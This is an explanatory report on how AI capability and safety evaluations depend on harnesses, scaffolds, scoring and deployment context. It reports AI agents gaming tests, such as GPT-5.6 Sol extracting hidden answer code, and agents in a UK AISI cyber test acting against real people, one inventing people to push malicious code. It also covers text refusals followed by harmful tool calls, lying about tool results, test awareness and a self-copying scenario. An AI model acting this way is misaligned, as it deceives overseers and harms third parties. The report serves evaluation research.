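Many people compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness. The Next Web also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, up from a score of 30.2 per cent. If *C* includes every harness built so far, ARC-AGI-3 may no longer distinguish between the two companies' models.

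ARC Prize's testing policy now allows both harnesses, with a label on each result. The policy bases each score on a single run, so differences of a point or two among the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance. It also limits spending to $10,000 a run, although every Astra run in the table cost more than $17,000.

### Dangerous capabilities with safeguards off

If a filtered model completes none of 20 simulated cyberattacks, it may lack the skill, or the filter may have stopped it. Evaluators switch the filter off to find out which. They also want to know what would happen if the filter failed. It might, because some prompts get past even the best-defended systems, and UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing such prompts in February 2026.

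UK AISI's *Incident Report* says its cyber evaluations are meant to measure a model's maximum capability. UK AISI therefore routinely disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block help with attacks. It also gave the agents open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it. The report adds that the public cannot get the models in this form.

The institute's tests include 95 short tasks and several simulated networks called cyber ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises results in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks on average. The model also finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company in two of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* later reported three successes in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and six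 in ten for another model.

Those successes show that the models can carry out long attacks in at least one configuration. They don't show that a customer could get the same help, because the customer's requests have to pass the filters. They also don't show that the attack would work on a real company. UK AISI points out that the ranges are small, undefended networks, and it declined to draw conclusions about defended ones.

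Failures with the safeguards off are more useful for judging the public product. A filter can block a harmful reply but doesn't make the model more skilled. If a model with strong tools, a large budget and no filter can't complete an attack, the filtered version with the same tools and budget probably can't either. The inference is weaker if the evaluators spent little or used a poor scaffold, because an outsider may spend more and use a better one.

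Switching off a filter doesn't necessarily remove the refusals a model learned in training. A model might refuse to carry out an attack it could perform, and a tester who counted the refusal as a failure would underestimate the model's capability. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and what it calls a "railfree" version.

These permissive conditions carry their own risks. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a cyber test. The institute had run one challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

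The incident shows that Mythos 5 can plan and attempt such a deception. The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8 per cent, is a poor estimate of how often a customer's agent would do the same. The filters were off, the task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. UK AISI can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

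### How to score cheating

Evaluators can also change a capability score without altering the model or its configuration. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

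In June, METR (2026) ran these tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
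|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures come from the same weights and runs. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. Excluding the runs that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

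The usual rule counts every cheating attempt as a failure, although Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting cheating as success could overstate Sol's ability, because copying an answer doesn't show that a model can work one out. Sol's honest ability probably lies between the two results, but to measure it, METR would have to close the loopholes and repeat the tasks.

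If the question is instead whether Sol can find weaknesses in the software around it, the exploits count as successes and are direct evidence that it can. A capability claim therefore has to name a scoring rule as well as a set of configurations. Sol is not unusual in cheating, since UK AISI found that every model it analysed tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations.

### Standard or best-effort harnesses

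A standard harness is useful for comparing models. If two models have the same tools, budget and instructions, a difference in their scores comes from the models or from how well each suits that harness. Without fixed conditions, a developer can spend months building a scaffold for its own model and test a rival's with default settings. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI companies announce successes and not failures, often without stating the cost or how much people helped. A fixed test on a fixed list of problems prevents both the unequal setup and the selective reporting.

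A shared harness may still favour one model over another. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 withholds earlier reasoning from every model, which hurts a model that learned to rely on that reasoning more than one that learned to keep good notes. The shared conditions can therefore determine the ranking, and they can also be much weaker than any setup a customer would use.

Best-effort testing avoids that problem. Customers will use the memory features that come with a product, and attackers will look for whatever works. But the search for a better set-up has no clear stopping point, and a tester who keeps trying until the score looks good will sometimes report a lucky result. The Next Web quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call this practice "benchmaxxing". A best-effort score also depends on the effort, which differs between evaluators and is hard to describe.

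Best-effort tests are the better guide to dangerous capabilities, because the more harmful mistake is to conclude that a model can't do something when it can. If the hospital's safety officer wants to know whether the model could help a malicious employee hide an overdose, a failure in a minimal harness is weak evidence that it couldn't. A standard harness, preferably run at several budgets, is more useful to a purchaser choosing between two models. Neither kind of score directly estimates how the hospital's own agent will perform.

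Evaluators have begun to agree on what to publish. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, released *Best Practice* (2026), its guidance on automated tests of language models. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says the intended readers are outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a related series, asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand a result and use it responsibly.

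Some benchmarks already publish their harness and budget in detail. ARC Prize publishes its harness code and a configuration file for each model, and it declares any extra tools. For a set of unsolved mathematics problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) lists the tools (Python, a command line and web search), a budget of one million output tokens per attempt, and four attempts per problem. Readers can tell from such a list whether a model failed after one attempt with a small budget or several with large budgets.

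Methods for testing finished applications are less settled. According to UK AISI, members of the international network agreed in San Diego in December 2025 that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but they had no established method. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) still found in July that much of the research had focused on models, although people use models through applications such as the hospital's agent.

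## Do safety scores survive a change of prompt, format or scaffold?

Some scaffolds barely change average safety scores, but a single model's score on one test can rise or fall by more than 15 points when the scaffold changes. Giving the model a list of answers to choose from can change its score by as much. In recent tests, scores fell most when models that had refused requests in chat received tools that let them carry out those requests.

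### Two systems with the same weights

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that tests of the bare model cannot establish how a deployed system will behave. They write deployed behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the scaffold (including the prompt, memory, tools and user interface), and *C* is the context (the users, their tasks and the people who oversee the system).

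Vishwarupe and colleagues describe two systems that advise clinicians and run on the same weights. The first passes each question to the model and returns its first reply. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. If a clinician asks whether two drugs interact, the first system answers and the second asks for the missing facts. *M* is the same and *B* differs, so *M* alone does not determine *B*. Inferring *B* from a test of *M* therefore requires assuming that *S* and *C* stay fixed or make no difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that neither is usually true in practice.

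The argument is valid, and a single pair of systems is enough to prove its conclusion. But the conclusion only rules out inference without assumptions about the scaffold and the context, and the argument doesn't establish whether the refusal rate typically differs by one point or by fifty. A car's fuel consumption also depends on the driver and the road, but the official figure is still useful because buyers know from experience roughly how far real consumption departs from it. Similarly, if evaluators had tried many models in many realistic scaffolds and found that the refusal rate rarely moved by more than one point, the safety officer could rely on the laboratory's figure to within about a point, even though the weights would still not determine the rate.

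Vishwarupe and colleagues' experiment shows that a scaffold can improve behaviour, so the officer can't assume that 98 per cent is the best case. They also propose that evidence from a simpler level of testing gives "only an upper bound" for claims about a deployed system, but their result means this can't apply to scores in general.

### One instruction, three models

In that experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out information that a good answer would need. One prompt was plain, one told the model to ask for clarification, one told it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and one told it to help the user check the answer. Two coders who did not know which prompt had been used scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on several qualities,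 including how well it helped the user verify the answer.

For example, a patient who takes lisinopril for blood pressure might ask whether a potassium supplement is safe. A reply would score 2 for verification if it stated its assumptions, such as healthy kidneys, and named the blood test that would settle the matter.

| Model | Verification score, plain prompt | Verification score, "help the user check" prompt |
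|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

All 12 of Claude's transcripts under the verification prompt got the top score, so its improvement is unlikely to be chance. Llama's fall might be, since its scores did not differ significantly across the four prompts. GPT-4o's result contrasts with an illustration in the same paper, where GPT-4o with a verification prompt lists its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check them, and earns a 2. The illustration was not part of the blinded test, but it suggests that GPT-4o can sometimes respond to such an instruction. Each average in the table comes from only 12 transcripts, and the scaffolds were only system prompts. The experiment is still reason enough for the hospital not to choose its instructions based on another model's results.

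Published benchmarks would not have revealed the difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders read the papers behind 16 benchmarks and rate what each benchmark scores. None scored whether a reply helps the user check it. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that work under a company's policies, got even partial credit for measuring whether users can steer how the model reaches its answer. The coders agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.87), but they applied a strict standard that the researchers drew largely from work on human–computer interaction. The researchers accept that a standard from a different tradition would have produced a different audit.

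### Six models in four configurations

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models in four configurations on four safety benchmarks to find out how large the differences usually are. The October 2026 version analyses 60,112 scored answers. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A third benchmark, drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench, checks whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound alarming. The fourth measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion.

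In the direct configuration, the model receives the question and replies once. The other three configurations are common scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model reason, call a tool, read the result and continue, for up to five rounds.
- The multi-agent scaffold sends the model's draft to a second copy of the same model, which criticises anything unsafe, biased or false. The first copy may then revise the draft once.
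- Map-reduce has the model split the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, answer these, and a final call combines their answers.

Before collecting data, Gringras set a margin of two percentage points for treating a scaffold as equivalent to direct use. The hospital's safety officer allows the same margin. The table shows the share of safe answers across all the benchmarks and how many percentage points it changes under each scaffold.

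| Model | Direct (%) | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

(Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy. Gringras discarded 2,000 of its answers because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them.)

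On average, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold passed the equivalence test. Map-reduce clearly failed it, producing about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The ReAct result applies to a very mild scaffold. Its only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, and the models used a tool in 3,517 of 14,441 runs. In the other runs, about three-quarters, ReAct amounted to a single call with extra instructions. Gringras warns that the result may not hold for agents that retrieve outside information, as the hospital's agent does when it searches patient records.

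The multi-agent average combines changes in opposite directions. With a critic, the models' share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose by 4.1 points, but their accuracy on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. When Gringras tested ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold on each benchmark separately, only four of the eight comparisons met the two-point margin.

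### Multiple choice and open questions

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, but nurses rarely give an assistant answer options when they ask a question. Gringras therefore gave five of the models 220 questions in two forms, with answer options and without. The set included questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, for comparison.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice (% safe or correct) | Open-ended (% safe or correct) | Difference (points) |
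|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Changing the format also changed the models' ranking. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in the multiple-choice format, where it scored 57.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 42.1. In the open-ended format, Opus 4.6 came first with 75.0 per cent, and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0.

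Part of the difference may come from scoring. A program can score multiple-choice answers, but open-ended replies need a judge, which here was another language model. General leniency in the judge is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would probably have raised MMLU scores too, and they fell. The judge could still have been lenient about sycophancy and strict about facts. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole procedure of asking and scoring, and does not claim that the models are safer in either format.

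The study's history shows how much scoring can matter. In an earlier post about it, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras put the BBQ gap at 16.2 points. The open-ended score was the same as in the later version, but the multiple-choice score was 83.0 per cent in the post and 94.3 per cent in the later version. The post also describes a joint exercise in which American, British and Singaporean government institutes ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results, which they traced to how their programs read the answers and to limits on output length.

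A scoring error can look like the effect of a scaffold. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, Gringras's program searched each reply for a single capital letter and sometimes mistook the pronoun "I" for the chosen answer. Because one product encouraged long replies and another very short ones, the error widened the gap between their scores to 48 points. Correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points.

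### What map-reduce leaves out

Map-reduce also changes the format of the question, without the evaluator intending it. Suppose a passage describes two job applicants, Robert and Margaret, but gives no evidence of their mathematical ability. The question asks which of them is bad at mathematics, and the options are "Robert", "Margaret" and "not answerable". The model might split this into "What does the passage reveal about each applicant?" and "Which applicant is likely to struggle with mathematics?" The worker that gets the second question doesn't receive the original question or the "not answerable" option, so it may guess. The final call receives that guess along with the full question and its options.

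Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Lettered options appeared in 75 of the original questions, but they reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of the 148 second workers and 5 of the 125 third workers.

Gringras then added the answer options to every worker's prompt and repeated 200 of the BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. This recovered 91 per cent of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66 per cent for DeepSeek, 63 per cent for Mistral, 40 per cent for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. For most of the models, a good part of the drop seems to reflect a change in the task rather than in the model's values. The exact share is uncertain because the revised prompt also told the workers to consider the options, which may have helped by itself.

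The missing options can't fully explain the effect of map-reduce. Models scored 99.2 per cent on open-ended BBQ questions, which offer no options, yet map-reduce raised DeepSeek's rate of biased choices from 2.7 to 28.9 per cent on the questions without a clear answer. An open-ended question still gives the model the whole passage, whereas a map-reduce worker sees only its sub-question. A small comparison suggests that this loss of context matters. On 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 28 points, while a LangChain version that also shows every worker the original question lowered it by only 4.

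If the hospital's agent delegates work in this way, the missing text could be the note about a patient's penicillin allergy instead of a list of options. Gringras recommends that auditors record how much of the safety-critical text reaches each call.

### Small averages and large effects

Gringras calculated that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5 per cent of the variance in the answers' safety, compared with 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark. A reader could easily misread the smaller figure as evidence that scaffolds hardly matter.

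The figure is small partly because individual answers vary so much. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so if a share *p* of them are safe, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The average over the four configurations is about 73.7 per cent, which gives a variance of 0.194. The configurations' own averages (75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6 per cent) have a variance of only about 0.0009. Dividing the second variance by the first gives about 0.4 per cent, close to Gringras's more careful estimate. The gap between the highest and lowest averages, about one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions, can therefore account for only a tiny share of the variance.

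Effects in opposite directions also cancel out in the average. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent for Llama 4, but the average across the five models tested only moved from 33.8 to 34.2 per cent. The largest gap between a model's best and worst configurations on a single benchmark was 47.5 points, for DeepSeek on TruthfulQA.

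It is unclear why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions. Each sycophancy question introduces a user with certain views, and a model can copy those views into its sub-questions. Opus did this for about half the questions and Llama for about a quarter. Answers were sycophantic 74.6 per cent of the time when the sub-questions mentioned the user's views and 60.3 per cent when they did not. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, so it is only a possible explanation.

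A combined score can hide changes in refusals too. On XSTest and OR-Bench, map-reduce raised the average score by 8.4 points, and GPT-5.2 became much less likely to refuse harmless requests. But under the same scaffold, Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4 to 83.2 per cent, while its overall safety score rose by 0.9 points.

Gringras wrote the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, so small decisions about prompts or how answers are read may suit Opus better than the other models. However, all the models shared the same code, and most of the scoring simply compared answers with a key. Excluding Opus reduces the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, which is still clear, but the effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are no longer statistically significant. Replicating the study with software built by other means would be the best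 check. The study also covers only simple scaffolds and only bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal, so it leaves open whether tests for deception or dangerous knowledge are equally sensitive.

### Instructions, temperature and seeds

The wording of instructions can matter more than the number of calls. In another experiment, Gringras sent 300 BBQ questions through four-call chains that differed only in their instructions. With mild instructions, no model's accuracy differed from direct use by more than four points. When the instructions told the model to review its answer aggressively for bias, accuracy fell in all six models, with drops ranging from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral. The models had become too cautious, and the share of "unknown" replies to questions whose passage contained the answer rose from 9.4 to 31.6 per cent.

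Similar instructions to look for misconceptions instead improved every model's score on TruthfulQA, Llama 4's by 18.7 points. Gringras did not run the planned statistical tests on these results, so they are descriptive. Still, a hospital that adds "check your answer for bias" to its system prompt could make its agent less accurate, and would have to test its own wording to find out.

A model's reply can also change when the prompt stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated harmful requests with five random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Depending on the model, replies switched between refusal and compliance for 5 to 12 per cent of requests at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, and for 12 to 24 per cent at temperature 1.0. Judge noise alone accounted for some of the switches, including at least 9 of the 81 for Qwen 2.5 at temperature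 0.

The models refused most of the requests on every attempt, so the instability was concentrated in borderline cases. Higher temperatures made replies less stable but did not consistently raise or lower the overall compliance rate. The overall refusal rate can therefore be a better guide to behaviour at a different temperature than the result for any single request. If a model refuses a harmful request 80 per cent of the time, it will probably pass a test that sends the request once.

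### From refusing in chat to acting

All of Gringras's scaffolds end with a text answer, and none gives the model a tool that could do harm, whereas the hospital's agent can change a drug order. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that this difference undermines a common kind of propensity test, in which evaluators describe a situation and ask the model what it would do.

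To treat the replies as evidence about agents, an evaluator must make two assumptions. The first, which the paper calls scaffold-generalization, is that the model's replies to descriptions of situations match what it does in real situations inside a scaffold. The second, situation-generalization, is that its behaviour in some real situations carries over to the rest. The paper concentrates on scaffold-generalization and gives four reasons to doubt it: an agent receives different inputs, can produce different outputs, interacts with its surroundings over many steps, and processes information with the help of memory and planning prompts.

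Their example is an AI system that learns it will be replaced tomorrow and can secretly copy itself. In a questionnaire, the model reads these facts in a few sentences and answers whether it would make the copy. A real agent would learn of its replacement from an email, among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy. Nobody would tell it that it faced a moral choice, and it could do many things besides answer yes or no.

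These differences make a mismatch plausible, but they don't establish how large it is. Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is irrelevant. For example, tools greatly improve accuracy on questions about dates, which shows that a scaffold changes what a model can do, not that it changes the model's propensities. They also cite a more persuasive direct comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models acting as agents, with no jailbreak, often carried out harmful tasks that they had refused in chat. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question is open.

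Two papers from October 2026 add to that evidence. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared text refusals with tool calls, using 2,304 prompts and five models. The models refused unsafe requests in text but still made the corresponding tool calls, and a model's refusal rate in chat did not reliably indicate how safely it acted. In the worst cases, a model carried out 66 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat. If the hospital's model were that inconsistent, it could refuse 980 of the laboratory's 1,000 requests in chat and carry out about 650 of those as an agent. This is an extreme case, not a forecast, but the gap is far larger than any average effect in Gringras's study.

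The researchers also measured the models' internal signal that accompanies refusal in chat. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal eliminated only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so its weakening seems to be only part of the cause.

A model can even refuse a request in text and act on it with a tool call in the same reply. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found this in open-weight models that received plain harmful requests and could decide for themselves whether to use a tool. Cartagena and Teixeira had already reported the same result for leading commercial models. The paper also tests whether training models on text refusals fixes the problem. In three cases, the training carried over to tool calls without damaging the harmless behaviour that the researchers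 checked, although they ran each case with only one random seed. In other cases, it caused new faults. Qwen2.5-7B began to repeat the tokens that start a tool call, while Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using tools even for harmless requests.

A harness that scores only the model's text would count such a reply as a refusal, even if the agent had already sent the drug order. The hospital's engineers therefore have to score the tool calls as well as the text.

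## Can behaviour in use be forecast before release?

A developer can often forecast to within a factor of two how frequently a model will misbehave in ordinary chat. Some forecasts are much worse, and OpenAI's have not been clearly more accurate than assuming that a new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Forecasts are weakest for very rare failures, for new uses, and for problems that spread from one running copy of a model to another.

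### Reweighting a test result

Written descriptions predict test scores only roughly, so forecasters start from measured failures instead. Let *q*(*s*) be the share of requests in use that are of kind *s*, and let *f*(*s*) be the share of those requests on which the system fails. The overall failure rate *r* is a sum over all kinds of request:

*r* = Σ *q*(*s*) × *f*(*s*)

A test set rarely has the same mix of requests as real use. If evaluators know the failure rate for each kind of request, they can weight those rates by the real mix instead of the test's.

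Suppose 500 of the laboratory's 1,000 harmful requests were blunt and 500 were disguised as clinical questions. The model complied with 2 of the blunt requests (0.4 per cent) and 18 of the disguised ones (3.6 per cent), so the published refusal rate is 98 per cent. At the hospital, 90 per cent of harmful requests are disguised. The forecast compliance rate there is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.28 per cent, so the safety officer should expect a refusal rate of about 96.7 per cent. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the rest cause no failures, the model will fail about 3 times in 100,000 requests.

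This forecast is right if the hospital's system fails on each kind of request as often as the laboratory's did. But suppose the hospital's agent has tools that the laboratory's model lacked, and it complies with 2 per cent of blunt requests and 12 per cent of disguised ones. The true rate is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 11 per cent, more than three times the forecast. Better data about the hospital's users would not have helped, because the officer already had the correct mix of requests. The forecast was wrong because failure rates depend on the configuration, and the laboratory measured them in a different one.

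### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer that already has a model in use can take its situations directly from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing personal identifiers. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
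2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the instructions of an automated grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

Because the sample is uniform, each kind of request appears about as often as it did in real use, and nobody has to list the kinds or estimate their shares. The forecast still assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, and that the new model behaves the same way in the simulation as in the live service.

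The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of disallowed content, such as harassment, and misaligned actions, such as lying about a tool's results. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests made through OpenAI's API, so the sample probably wouldn't cover a hospital's agent.

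### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary published in June, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues also checked whether the method predicts which problems will become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing set of tests built from real prompts that caused failures in the past. Across nine categories of disallowed content and three releases, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed any test prompt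 and the tests therefore showed no change between releases. That is a real weakness in the tests, but in the other ten cases the simulation was right only slightly more often, in nine cases against seven.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
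| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was impressive, because the rate tripled and the simulation predicted almost all of the increase. For harassment and fabricated facts, assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue would have given a closer forecast than the simulation did.

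Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat that assumption, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). A forecast scores worse the less probable it made the observed number of failures. OpenAI had filed one set of forecasts on 6 March, before the release, and these failed the same test. The forecasts in the table come from an improved simulation that OpenAI filed on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

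The researchers point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes the old rates hard to beat as forecasts. Where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them. In five categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of two or more. In two of those five, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the actual rate moved in the opposite direction from the forecast.

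### Where the largest errors came from

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Either changed prompts or an unrealistic simulation could cause such an error. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had already had with it. The prompts and weights were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference in the failure rate came mainly from the test environment. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to old and new prompts to isolate the effect of the prompts.

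The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, which they have since changed. In the formula, OpenAI's *q*(*s*) was roughly right, but its *f*(*s*) was sometimes badly wrong, as in the hospital's second forecast. Even with the weights, the real prompts and full knowledge of its own service, OpenAI could not reproduce the rate of calculator hacking. An outside deployer who changes the tools or serving software has much less reason to trust a rate from somebody else's set-up.

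An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was accurate either, because the two kinds of error can partly cancel. For the typical category, the live rate also varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. OpenAI sometimes edits the system prompt during a deployment, which may explain some of this variation, and a serving fault could have a similar effect. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

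The simulation was better at revealing that calculator hacking existed. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later replayed that release, their automated search found it. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

### Agents and outside auditors

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, whose actions depend on files, networks and other systems that change constantly. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore used a second language model to simulate the results of the agent's tool calls, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used a coding agent.

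To test realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. With all of these, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about the same as guessing.

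Realistic transcripts could still have the wrong failure rates. OpenAI tested this more directly by replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misaligned behaviour were "just about" within the error bars of those in the original sessions. The sessions came from employees whose code OpenAI had on record, so the result may not hold for a customer's systems.

Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for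 guessing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to learn roughly which problems are common, but not to detect a modest change between releases. Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without it, forecasts for misaligned actions were off by a factor of 3.1 on average instead of 2.5, although that difference could be due to chance.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured *f*(*s*) will be too low, even if the evaluators chose the right situations. Replayed conversations should reduce this problem because real people wrote the prompts.

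Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and searched that reasoning for any thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test (%) | Mentions an alignment test (%) | Reasons about oversight (%) |
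|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00 | 0.00 | 29.06 |

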